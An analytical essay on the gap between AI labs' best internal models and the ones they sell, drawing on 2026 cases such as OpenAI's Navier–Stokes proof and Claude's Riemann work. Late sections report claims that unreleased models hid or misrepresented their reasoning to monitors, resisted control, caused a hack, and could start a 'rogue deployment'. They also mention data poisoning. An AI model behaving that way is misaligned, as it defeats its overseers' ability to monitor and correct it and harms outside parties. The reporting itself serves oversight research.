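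The post announced ten new results in mathematics and theoretical computer science, all from an internal version of Astra. Nobody had made progress on any of the problems for at least a decade. One problem concerned groups, which are mathematical descriptions of sets of symmetries. A group is sofic if shuffles of a finite deck of cards can approximate it. Every group mathematicians had examined was sofic, but Astra constructed one that isn't.

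According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI’s Astra solves 10 long-open math problems and publishes the proofs* (2026), OpenAI published 249 pages of manuscripts, with a certificate for each result in Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof. Lean doesn't check whether the formal statement matches the original problem, so a mathematician still has to confirm that. OpenAI put the token cost of all ten solutions at about $2,000 at Sol's prices, or $200 each. The low cost suggests that the results came from the model's ability rather than an enormous search.

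Astra reached its first customers on 3 September, 33 days after the blog post and 56 days after Sol. It was about 1.6 months ahead of trend on Epoch's general index. But its gains over Sol varied a lot between fields, as these scores from OpenAI's launch announcement show:

| Test | Field | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3 | Unfamiliar puzzles | 7.8% | 99.9% |
| Terminal-Bench Science 0.1 | Scientific research tasks | 22.4% | 64.6% |
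| AutomationBench | Professional work | 18.1% | 41.4% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Coding | 37.3% | 57.9% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Mathematics | 83.0% | 97.6% |
| Agents' Last Exam | Computer use | 53.6% | 59.3% |
| DeepSWE v1.1 | Coding | 72.7% | 74.1% |
| BrowseComp | Web research | 90.4% | 91.5% |
| LifeSciBench | Life sciences | 59.9% | 60.3% |

Part of Astra's large gain on ARC-AGI-3 may come from the setup, because OpenAI ran Astra with its own software and changed two settings. The announcement also lists Astra and Sol as almost level on the Artificial Analysis index, at 61.2 and 60.9, but Artificial Analysis reported a gap of seven points. The two comparisons presumably used different versions of the index.

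### The Navier–Stokes run

Five days after Astra's release, OpenAI announced that it had a better model. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) credited the solution to an internal model "significantly more capable than GPT‑6 Astra".

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and engineers use them to design aircraft and forecast the weather. For about 90 years mathematicians didn't know whether a flow that starts smoothly can break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made this question one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each with a $1 million prize. OpenAI's agents proved that such a breakdown can happen when a smooth outside force acts on a fluid that starts at rest. The fluid spirals inwards and stretches into an ever thinner, faster vortex, while its total energy stays finite.

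OpenAI had been training the new model since 28 August. On Tuesday 1 September, its staff heard rumours that someone had solved two Millennium problems, and they set agents to work on all the open ones. The group that solved Navier–Stokes had about 10,000 agents running at once and reached the proof on Saturday 5 September, about 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra then spent 17 hours formalizing the proof in Lean and verifying it.

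These figures are consistent only if the first agents started after about 8 a.m. on 1 September. The run had therefore been going for between one day and a little over two and a half days when OpenAI launched Astra on 3 September. So when OpenAI put Astra on sale, it already had a stronger model working on some of the hardest problems in mathematics.

OpenAI may even have had the first major result by then. Nearly 100 agents spent about 50 hours on a related question about the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity, and showed that those flows can break down too. If these agents started at the same time as the others, they finished on 3 September or early the next day. OpenAI was then introducing Astra as "the world's most intelligent and aligned model". Its staff had good reason to think this was no longer true if unreleased models were counted, though it could have been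 true of models on sale.

The public knew nothing about this for several more days. On Sunday 6 September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published an essay warning that no lab had solved alignment well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* discusses the essay alongside the release of Astra on the Thursday before it and the announcement of the stronger model two days after it. Anyone reading the essay that Sunday would naturally have taken Astra as the latest evidence, although the lab had already finished the Navier–Stokes proof.

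Four days is far too short to pretrain a frontier model, so the training that began on 28 August was probably reinforcement learning on a pretrained model that OpenAI already had. If so, a lab can go from one frontier model to a noticeably stronger one in days once the pretrained model exists. OpenAI hasn't said which pretrained model it used, but it may have been the one Astra was built on.

It is hard to tell how much of the result came from the better model and how much from higher spending. The Decoder quotes the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown saying in August that Astra had solved no Millennium problems "(yet)" but that the company hadn't spent much on each one. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that executives said the September effort had cost "millions of dollars". The agents used about 300 billion output tokens across all the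 problems, which the software developer Simon Willison calculates would cost $15 million at Astra's public price. The 130 billion used for Navier–Stokes would cost $6.5 million at the same rate, more than 30,000 times the average price of the ten August results, though OpenAI priced those at Sol's rates.

The agents also had help from people. OpenAI's staff gave different groups different versions of the question, so that some tried to prove that flows stay smooth and others tried to prove the opposite. After the Euler result, the staff moved agents over from other problems and showed them that solution. They used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to collect the best ideas from each group and pass them to the others. And the rumours probably helped, because they suggested that the time had come to try. (The rumours turned out to concern a result on the Euler equations by Levent Alpöge of Anthropic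 and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, and a dispute over credit followed.)

A fair comparison would give Astra the same agents, prompts and budget. Without one, the proof is strong evidence that OpenAI had a very powerful system, but weaker evidence of how far the model alone was ahead of Astra. OpenAI says that the model's benchmark results were unprecedented, including in mathematics, and that this was one reason it tried the Millennium problems. Outsiders couldn't check this. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* described the agents as running on an advanced model that the public could not use.

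### Whether GPT-6.2 Astra is the Navier–Stokes model

The best evidence that it is comes from Altman. At the start of November he spoke at the opening of ADIPEC, an energy conference in Abu Dhabi. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *奥特曼：攻下千禧难题的GPT，即将上线* (2026) that he had confirmed that the Navier–Stokes model was the next GPT and would be out soon. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November.

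The same article mentions that a model labelled "gpt-6.2-astra" was handling 19.8% of the traffic behind Codex. That suggests OpenAI was testing GPT-6.2 before launch, as one would expect, but the label doesn't link the model to the Navier–Stokes run.

OpenAI marketed the new model largely on value. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, it promises better results on demanding tasks with fewer output tokens. Rojas lists the model's price as $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, a fifth less than GPT-6 Astra. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026), the new model beat GPT-6 Astra by 5.2 points on Agents' Last Exam and by 9 points on Terminal-Bench Science, both at less than a third of the cost.

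These gains are inconclusive. The first is nearly as large as the 5.7 points by which Astra had beaten Sol on the same test, but the second is much smaller than Astra's 42-point gain. Epoch's index put GPT-6.2 Astra roughly level with Fable 5.2, which Anthropic had released eight days earlier. One might have expected a clearer lead from a model that was already well ahead of Astra in early September and still improving. But OpenAI may have made the product smaller or cheaper to run, and a benchmark that gives one agent a limited budget wouldn't measure what 10,000 agents could do.

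The Navier–Stokes proof may not have come from a single model. OpenAI moved its agents to a further-trained version during the run, and training was still under way when the company announced the proof. If 凤凰网 reported Altman correctly, GPT-6.2 Astra is probably a later product of the same line of training rather than the checkpoint that found the proof.

If it is the same line, 73 days passed between the proof and general access. If it isn't, OpenAI may still have been holding back a stronger model in early December, three months after the proof.

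The model also seems to have improved in the meantime. 凤凰网 credits the same line with 721 papers that OpenAI published on 6 October, which resolved more than 100 long-open problems, and with several further results on 26 October. It cites the AI commentator Andrew Curran, who found that each October problem had taken a single prompt and about three hours on average, without the 10,000 agents. The October problems may have been easier than Navier–Stokes, so comparing them with it is an imperfect way to measure progress. Still, the comparison suggests that OpenAI's staff could by then get important results from the model with fairly little computation, while customers were still using GPT-6 Astra.

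### Claude and the Riemann hypothesis

The zeros of the zeta function, the points where it equals zero, contain detailed information about how the prime numbers are distributed. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann proposed that all the zeros that matter for this lie on a single line. Before August 2026, mathematicians had proved that at least 41.6% of them do.

On 10 August, Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) announced that an unreleased research version of Claude had raised the figure to 67.2%. Jarred Sumner, an employee who is not a mathematician, had asked it to "take a real stab" at the whole hypothesis. It tried 650 ideas, none of which worked. Sumner told it to try again, and it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 copies of itself. Two of these developed the main ideas, 13 contributed others, and another 13 checked the arguments. Sumner mostly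 sent messages of encouragement, such as "keep going" and "believe in yourself".

The result combined two lines of research in a way nobody had before. Claude searched 54 papers to check that the finding was new, and then proved it again from scratch. Two of Anthropic's mathematicians, Alpöge and Ralph Furman, studied the proof, and two outside experts examined the paper. Claude also worked with another employee on a version that Lean could check.

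The August result took 31 million output tokens in total, which would cost about $1,550 at Astra's launch price. The Navier–Stokes proof took about 4,000 times as many. The August result is therefore better evidence of what one unreleased model could do on an ordinary budget, though the problem was less famous.

Anthropic's flagship public model at the time was Fable 5. Fable 5.1 came out 22 days later, on 1 September, but it's unclear whether the research version was an early form of it. In OpenAI's comparison table, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 both score 87.8% on the hardest FrontierMath problems, so Fable 5.1 doesn't look like a big advance in mathematics. On Terminal-Bench Science, however, Fable 5.1 scores 52.6% and Fable 5 scores 21.4%.

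Alpöge published a proof of the hypothesis on 20 November, 102 days after Anthropic's post. Few people had expected one soon, which was reasonable given the mathematics. Anthropic had written that it did not expect Claude's techniques to lead to a proof, and Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* had said that the problem was no closer to a solution than a week earlier.

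The proof came as a library of about 17 million lines of Lean code, without a paper to explain it. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that two organisations that work on Lean and its mathematical library endorsed it the next day. Alpöge says he started with an easier setting and steered the search towards one where he might be able to combine two ideas. He credits Claude with a crucial suggestion near the end. Alpöge, who had thought about the problem since his student days, therefore did part of the work himself, whereas no mathematician played such a role with Sumner in August.

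Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November, 11 days before the proof became public. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Researcher Claims to Solve Riemann Problem With Claude* (2026) reports that on the Sunday night before, 15 November, Alpöge messaged Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to ask about announcing it. Alpöge therefore believed he had a proof within six days of Fable 5.2's release. If the work took longer than that, at least some of it relied on an older model or one that customers could not yet use.

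News reports credit the November proof to "Claude" without giving a version, so the proof does not establish that Anthropic had a stronger model than Fable 5.2. Fable 5.2 is a plausible candidate because the 5.2 models had already formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem during testing, so they could produce a very large formal proof. An unreleased research model is also plausible, since Anthropic had used one on the same subject in August.

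The announcement came just after Anthropic completed its stock market flotation. Alpöge called the timing "horrible" but said he could not have lived with waiting longer. The timing of the announcement had little to do with any product. If he had waited, outsiders would have learned later about both the result and the evidence of what Anthropic's models could do.

### Fast successors and models held back

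| Stronger model | Lab's public flagship at the time | First public sign | Next public flagship or model of the same class | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's gold-medal model | o3 | 19 July 2025 | GPT-5, a different model | 19 days |
| Mythos Preview | Opus 4.6 | Early April 2026 | Fable 5, of the same class | About 9 weeks |
| Internal version of Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Late July to 1 August 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 33 days from 1 August |
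| Navier–Stokes model | GPT-6 Astra | 8 September 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra, probably related | 70 days |
| Research version of Claude | Fable 5 | 10 August 2026 | Fable 5.1, relation unclear | 22 days |

OpenAI held back its stronger gold-medal model. It released GPT-5 soon after the contest result, but GPT-5 did not give customers the ability that the gold-medal model had shown in the contest.

In the cases of Mythos Preview and Astra, a stronger model followed quickly, and the lab had that model, or one of the same class, for some time before customers got it. Fable 5 followed Opus 4.8 after 12 days, and GPT-6 Astra followed Sol after 56. OpenAI published Astra's ten results 23 days after it started rolling out Sol, and it must have had Astra for longer than that to produce and write up the proofs. A short interval between two releases therefore doesn't mean that the lab built the second model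 in that time. It may have spent part of the interval testing a model it already had.

The Navier–Stokes model is the clearest case of a stronger model already existing at a release, because OpenAI was using it when Astra went on sale. It may also be a case of a fast successor, depending on how it is related to GPT-6.2 Astra. Anthropic clearly withheld a research model in August, but the later Riemann proof is about equally consistent with a public model and an unreleased one.

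The times in the table start when outsiders first heard about a model, which is later than when the lab first had it, and some end with a product that may not be the same model. They therefore don't show how long labs keep their models private. The Navier–Stokes model has the best-documented start, and its first public mention came 11 days after training began. Without the proof, OpenAI might have waited much longer to mention it.

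### How far a mathematical result stands for general capability

Proofs are unusually good evidence that a lab has an impressive system. A lab can train a model towards a benchmark, but not on the solution to a problem that nobody has solved. Lean also lets outsiders check the result without having access to the model or trusting the company.

Anyone who claims that a model has solved an open problem has to check that the solution is new. In October 2025, an OpenAI vice president claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The model had instead found solutions in existing papers that Thomas Bloom, who maintains the list of Erdős problems, didn't know about. Bloom called the claim "a dramatic misrepresentation", but described the Astra results ten months later as "big news".

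A major result doesn't prove that the model behind it is secret, either. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reports that Alpöge used Claude Fable 5 on 19 July 2026 to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in algebra. Anthropic had first released Fable 5 almost six weeks earlier, so any customer with the same idea and enough patience might have found the counterexample first.

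People can have a model for months, inside a lab or outside it, before anyone discovers what it can do, so the date of a result does not show when the ability appeared. Claude's responses expressed doubt that it could make progress on the Riemann problem, and it needed a prompt that encouraged it. A similar prompt had helped with the Jacobian conjecture. In both cases the model could probably have produced the result earlier with the right prompt. OpenAI tried the Navier–Stokes problem with its new model partly because of a rumour.

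Mathematics also suits these models because a computer can check the answers. In Axios' *AI is changing math*, the MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland says that Claude's August work went beyond "just solving specific problems that are fed into it", since Claude found an interesting result that nobody had asked for. Finding such a result takes a broader ability than answering set questions, but still a mathematical one.

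OpenAI published Astra's proofs a month before outsiders could use the model, which allows a rough test of how well the proofs predicted its wider abilities. Astra did turn out to be a capability jump, with large gains in mathematics, scientific research tasks and puzzles. But proofs for ten problems that had resisted experts for a decade or more might have suggested a much larger jump than a lead of 1.6 months over the trend, and when Epoch AI tried Astra on its own staff's work, the average grade was 65%. Someone who had seen only the proofs on 1 August would have been right to expect a large gain in hacking, where success is also easy to check. Astra's score on recent software flaws was seven times Sol's. But its score on LifeSciBench rose by less than half a point, so the same person would have been wrong to expect much improvement in the life sciences.

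## Why a lab's best model may not be the one it sells

The release gap is the difference between a lab's best internal model and its best public one. Measured in time, it is the delay between when a lab has a working model and when customers can use that model or an equally good one. Measured in capability, it is the difference in score between the best internal and best public models on a given day.

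The length of the delay depends on which event it is measured from. In *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, Buck and Anders count about seven months from the end of GPT-4's pretraining to its release, and ten months from the first known existence of an early version of o1 to its release. A model fresh from pretraining isn't very useful, though, so first internal use is usually a better starting point. In *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues report that Anthropic had Mythos Preview available internally for at least six weeks before announcing it. Fable 5 was released to the public about nine weeks after that announcement, so Anthropic's staff had a model of this class at least fifteen weeks before ordinary customers did.

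Two models can differ in capability even when a lab releases them on the same day. Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 together, but Fable 5 was a generation behind on hacking tasks because its safeguards route such requests to an older model. The two were equally capable at most other work.

The release gap is also separate from how much a lab relies on AI, because a lab with no gap could still let its AI agents run much of its research. Stix and colleagues defined internal deployment as covering only systems that outsiders can't use. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) rejects that definition because labs also give sensitive internal jobs, such as writing training code, to models they sell. It proposes the term "unreleased models" for those that outsiders can't use.

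### Why labs hold models back

Labs most often cite safety work as their reason for delaying a release. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) notes that OpenAI spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and further development before releasing GPT-4. This kind of delay lasts until the lab is satisfied with the safeguards, so it could continue indefinitely if the lab can't find adequate ones.

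A model may also be unfinished as a product, as OpenAI's gold-medal model may have been. More training fixes this, and labs that want to sell the model have a strong incentive to do it quickly.

A very large model may be too expensive to offer at a price many customers would pay, and every chip that serves customers is unavailable for research. One researcher told Field and colleagues that $100,000 of computing might do AI research worth $1 million in salaries. A lab can reduce the cost of serving customers by distillation, which means training a smaller, cheaper model on the large model's answers. Customers then get much of the large model's ability, but the lab may keep the original for internal use.

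Once rivals can send a model questions, they can also distil it without permission. Fast Company Middle East reports that one actor allegedly prompted Google's Gemini more than 100,000 times to work out what made it so capable. Limiting access makes this kind of copying harder, and keeping the model internal prevents it.

Governments can delay a release or reverse one, as in the case of Fable 5's suspension. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) points out that some models never leave the company at all. A lab doesn't need to decide this at the start, because it can keep postponing a release until a newer model makes the old one pointless to sell.

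People outside the lab usually can't tell which of these reasons applies. A model waiting for two more weeks of safety tests looks the same to them as one the lab will never sell.

*Model access for third-parties*, a forum post from late June 2026, sorts the ways in which outsiders end up with less than insiders into five mechanisms, starting with the one its author expects to be the most severe. The post is about outside safety researchers and auditors, but the mechanisms apply to ordinary customers too:

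| Mechanism | What outsiders lack | Is it temporary? |
|---|---|---|
| Non-release | The model itself | No, unless the lab changes its mind or sells an equally good model |
| Deployment lag | Weeks or months of earlier use | Yes for each model, but the next one starts a new lag |
| Safeguards | Help with tasks the public version refuses | Usually not, though approved users may get exceptions |
| Cost and rate limits | Enough computing to use the model heavily | Often, as prices for a given ability fall, but the newest model may stay expensive |
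| Elicitation techniques | Tools such as fine-tuning, which is further training for a particular task | Only if the lab starts offering the same tools |

The post's author expected safeguards to matter little, but some of the researchers who replied disagreed. One used Fable for strategy research and found that it blocked requests reasonably often over about five days, though the work was mostly reviewing documents and thinking problems through. Another used about two million tokens on experiments with small models and had no trouble. The gap that safeguards create can therefore range from zero to large, depending on the researcher.

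### Turning a delay into a capability gap

If progress is steady, the two measures of the gap are related by a simple formula:

capability gap = rate of progress × delay

At a rate of 14 points a year on Epoch's general index, a two-month release delay means a gap of about 2.3 points between a lab's best model and the one it sells, and a six-month delay means a gap of 7. If the rate doubled to 28 points a year, the same delays would mean gaps of 4.7 and 14 points, so customers could fall twice as far behind the lab's staff without any change in its release schedule.

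Seven points is slightly more than the gain from GPT-5.5 to GPT-6 Astra. Since the leading labs replace their best public model about every eight weeks, a lab that waited six months to release each model would have one about three models ahead of the one its customers use.

The formula works only on average, because capabilities rise in steps. Epoch AI has found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have been four months and 8 points behind the best closed ones. At 14 points a year, a four-month lag should mean a gap of only 4.7 points. A closed model had probably jumped well past the level the open models later reached. Similarly, a lab's model that is one month from release may be far ahead of its current product if it is a capability jump, or barely ahead if it is a modest upgrade.

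### Whether the gap will widen

The case for a widening gap has three premises: AI speeds up AI research, so capabilities rise faster; release delays don't shrink enough to cancel this out; and labs gain more from keeping their best model than from selling it. The first two would be enough to widen the gap in capability, and the third would also make the delays longer.

The best evidence that AI is speeding up research comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks working at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees and looked at internal data, including results for unreleased models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous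 year and a half, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. It also reports METR's tentative guess that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

Other methods gave rates from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old one, and including models from all labs gave 1.4 times. At 1.4 times 14 points a year, a six-month delay would create a gap of about 10 points instead of 7. METR suggested that the all-lab figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its acceleration, or because its models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than other labs' models.

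*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration at Anthropic. But most of the evidence came from tasks with clear answers, and outsiders can't fully check METR's reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing information that could help other developers go faster.

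It is also hard to say how much faster researchers are working. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), of METR, put this figure into several economic models, all of which implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's output. The calculation assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be, and others at METR disagree with the conclusion. Even a researcher who is twice as productive may have to wait for chips to run experiments. Computing power came up as a possible limit on automated research in 11 of Field and colleagues' 25 interviews.

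If progress keeps accelerating, a fixed delay will matter more each year. *Model access for third-parties* illustrates this with a forecast of how much AI will speed up software research. In June 2028, insiders work 2.8 times as fast as they would without AI, while outsiders using models six months older work about 1.5 times as fast. By February 2029, the figures are 84 and 3.3. These figures come from a scenario and are not evidence that the gap will grow this way. According to the post, they probably overstate the difference, because outsiders will often do work that AI helps with less.

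The evidence on release delays is mixed. The forum post's author guesses that public models will lag the best internal ones by three to six months, and expects longer lags because governments are slow and more capable models need more checking. Buck and Anders think competition now pushes labs to release models soon after training and testing them, and would probably keep OpenAI from holding back a leading model for seven months today. OpenAI's recent record partly supports them. If GPT-6.2 Astra came from the training run that produced the Navier–Stokes proof, customers got it 81 days after that run began.

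But delays have to shrink a lot to keep the capability gap constant. GPT-4's seven months came when the frontier was rising by about 6 points a year, so they were worth about 3.5 points. The fifteen weeks or more between Anthropic's first internal use of Mythos Preview and the release of Fable 5 were worth at least 4 points at today's rate. The delay had roughly halved, but the gap was slightly larger. (The comparison is generous to the recent case, since the GPT-4 figure starts at the end of pretraining and the Mythos figure starts later, at internal use.)

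The claim that labs gain by keeping their best model is the most doubtful of the three. Ashwin Acharya and Oscar Delaney defended it in a 2025 AI Frontiers article, arguing that a model that can do research is most valuable to a company that builds models, and that selling it gives rivals the same help. They noted that Google already had a coding assistant, trained on the company's own data, that only its employees could use. As models get better at research, the incentive to keep them grows, and the public and policymakers could end up knowing least about the most capable systems.

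Field and colleagues heard the same reasoning in their interviews. Competitive advantage came up in 12 transcripts, limited computing power in 10, and the risk of copying or misuse in 6. The need for revenue and investment, which is a reason to release, came up in 10. A startup founder argued that labs have to raise billions of dollars every year and that "holding a model back is expensive". Interviewees in 7 transcripts suggested that the government might stop a company from keeping such a model to itself, so government pressure doesn't always lengthen the gap. Interviewees in 4 argued that a lab could earn more by selling to industries it knows little about than by trying to do those industries' work itself.

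Revenue currently gives labs a strong reason to sell their best models. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd (2026) estimates frontier companies' revenue growth, excluding Google's Gemini, at 3.2 times in 2024, 4.7 times in 2025 and an annualised 8 times in 2026. Revenue also pays for computing power, so a lab that stopped selling better models would have less money to train them.

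*Model access for third-parties* called it plausible that Mythos-level models would be the last generation on general sale, but its author lowered this to "maybe 10%" after a reader brought up revenue. The post appeared while Fable 5 was suspended, and Anthropic and OpenAI have both released stronger models since.

But a lab can make money without selling its best model. It only has to sell one that is good enough to compete, which could be a smaller model distilled from the best one. Competition therefore limits the gap between a lab's best model and the one it sells mainly when rivals are close. In November 2026 the best public models from Anthropic and OpenAI were roughly level on Epoch's index, so it would have been hard for either company to compete with a much weaker model. Buck and Anders expect this pressure to ease if one company's AI speeds up its research enough to give it a clear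 lead. That company would then lose its main reason for releasing its best model.

Open-weight models also limit how long a lab can hold back its better models. They are about four months behind, so a lab that stopped improving its product could soon be charging for something customers could download. But Buck and Anders think open-weight models probably owe a good deal to distillation. If so, the limit is weaker than it looks, because open-weight developers would have less to distill from if the leading labs stopped releasing better models.

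### How good the evidence of a large gap is

Company statements are the most direct evidence, but companies choose what to disclose. OpenAI praised its Navier–Stokes model when it could use the proof to impress customers and investors. A company that wanted to hide a lead from its rivals would say nothing. Published statements therefore show that release gaps exist, but they are a poor guide to how common or large those gaps are.

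A mathematical proof is harder to fake, but it doesn't give the model a score on a general index, so it can't be converted into points or months.

Outside testing in early 2026 suggested that the gap between labs' internal models and the best publicly documented ones was modest. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which gave METR access to them. It found none that was significantly more capable than the best models publicly documented as of 19 May. Those documented models included Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which had published test results but still wasn't available to the public. So the four companies probably had no much stronger secret model in February and March, but their customers may not have had access to the best models.

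The strongest claims came eight months later, in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, an Axios report of 24 November (Mills, 2026). More than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI said that both companies had unreleased models "far more powerful" than their public ones and had struggled to make them safe enough to release. They said the models had been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests, and the most advanced had sometimes hidden their reasoning or given monitors a misleading version of it. Staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and whether to train new ones at all.

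Two dozen sources is a lot. Both companies had also released new flagship models in the previous fifteen days. If the sources were describing the situation at publication, the gap was large even just after a release, when one would expect it to be smallest. But the sources are anonymous, worried people are more likely to talk to a reporter, and "far more powerful" is imprecise. It could mean a lead in mathematics and hacking or one across the board.

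In the replies Mills printed, the companies didn't dispute that they had stronger models. OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and that it might slow down or hold back even if that put it at a disadvantage. Both positions make longer delays more likely.

Mills also reports that the Anthropic mathematician who proved the Riemann hypothesis in November used an unreleased research version of Claude, a detail missing from other news reports. If Mills is right, Anthropic was using a research model for mathematics around the time it released Fable 5.2, although the proof doesn't show how much better that model was. Anthropic had described the model behind its August result in similar terms, so the Axios report may conflate the two.

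Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 and asked whether they expected companies to release models capable of meaningfully speeding up AI research. Of the 20 who clearly addressed the question, ten expected companies to keep such models internal, four expected public release, and six gave more qualified answers. The study's abstract has a different count, in which 17 of the 25 expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve advanced coding or research systems for themselves.

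The sample wasn't random. The researchers invited 182 people, and ten of the 25 participants came through personal contacts and recommendations, so the interviews are more useful for the reasons people gave than for the percentages. The interviews are also more than a year old, and events have partly contradicted what most participants expected. The study counted any system that could meaningfully contribute to building frontier models, and by late 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI were selling models that could do this. The majority may still be right about more capable systems, or about the best version of each system.

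Both companies very likely had stronger models in late 2026 than the ones they sold. The known cases are good evidence for a gap of a few months. There is much less evidence for a gap of a year or more, and some reason to doubt one, because models that showed new abilities in the summer had public successors by the autumn.

### Why an unreleased model matters to outsiders

People who never use an unreleased model may still use something it helped to build. METR (2026) found that AI agents were doing significant engineering work at AI companies. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) describes internal use as "upstream" of public products because it affects which products appear and when. If an internal model writes training data or designs tests for its successor, the successor can inherit its mistakes. Acharya and Delaney were particularly worried about sabotage, and cited a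 2023 study in which as few as 100 poisoned training examples were enough to manipulate a model's answers. An attacker who corrupted an internal model could affect several later models this way.

Someone could also steal the model. A country that steals a lab's internal model can catch up at once, while one that copies the lab's public products is always behind. Stealing the model also avoids the cost of training, which Acharya and Delaney put at close to $1 billion for a frontier model in 2025. They described five security levels, from one that stops amateur hackers to one that withstands the most capable attackers in the world. Google had said its Gemini 2.5 model was in line with the second level. In July 2025, a US government employee accidentally leaked access to at least 52 of xAI's internal models, which suggests that theft may not always require much skill.

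The release gap makes model theft harder to prepare for. Hospitals and banks can test a public model to learn what attackers might do with it, but they can't test an unreleased one. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* notes that the damage a thief could do with an unreleased model may be especially hard to judge.

An unreleased model can also cause harm outside the lab without anyone stealing it, because labs connect their agents to tools, company systems and sometimes the internet. Mills reports that unreleased models were responsible for the 2026 hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In an early-2026 assessment, METR considered the related danger of a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without anyone's knowledge or permission. METR concluded that internal agents could plausibly have started a small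 one but could not have made it very hard to shut down. It expected that making one hard to shut down would become substantially easier for them in the following months.

Acharya and Delaney suggested treating the gap before release as an "adaptation buffer", in which security firms use the new model to find and fix flaws before attackers get anything similar. Anthropic did roughly this with Mythos Preview and its partners. Other organisations benefited when a partner fixed software they also used, but they couldn't use the model to check their own systems.

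## Forecasting what the next model will be able to do

People without access to an unreleased model can try to forecast it, and the lab has to do the same before training ends. They may forecast the model's training loss, its benchmark scores, or a particular dangerous ability, such as breaking into a well-defended network. Loss is the easiest of these to predict and dangerous abilities are the hardest, but loss matters to most people outside a lab only because it gives some indication of the other two.

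### Predicting the training loss

As models get bigger and train on more data, their loss falls along a smooth curve that researchers call a scaling law. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published the best-known version in 2022, after training more than 400 models:

loss = 1.69 + 406.4 ÷ N^0.34 + 410.7 ÷ T^0.28

N is the number of weights and T is the number of training tokens. The 1.69 is the loss that would remain with unlimited weights and data, since nobody can predict text perfectly. The other two terms shrink as N and T grow. For DeepMind's Chinchilla model, with 70 billion weights and 1.4 trillion tokens, the formula gives a loss of 1.94. Increasing both tenfold would take about a hundred times the computing power and reduce the loss to 1.81, a fall of only 6%.

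OpenAI used such a law to accurately predict GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of its computing power. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes a similar framework for choosing the design of a pretraining run.

A scaling law holds only for a given way of training, and a better algorithm or better data moves the whole curve. The constants are also less certain than they look. When Epoch AI refitted DeepMind's published data, it estimated the irreducible loss, which remains however large the model and dataset get, at 1.82 instead of 1.69. That difference matters a lot when extrapolating far ahead.

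Trends in pretraining loss can change sharply. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, November 2026) reported the pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity, of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. A fall from GPT-4.5's loss of about 0.876 to 0.70 would take eight years at the old rate and less than fourteen months at the new one.

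If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, a loss of 0.90 means that the model typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 41%, and a loss of 0.70 means about 50%.

Many people had believed that pretraining was levelling off. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, welcomed the data as rare evidence from a closed lab that it wasn't. For OpenAI, though, this belief was nearly correct until early 2026. The consultancy SemiAnalysis made a better forecast when it wrote, while the GPT-5 series was still OpenAI's latest, that the company had fixed its pretraining problems and would progress even faster.

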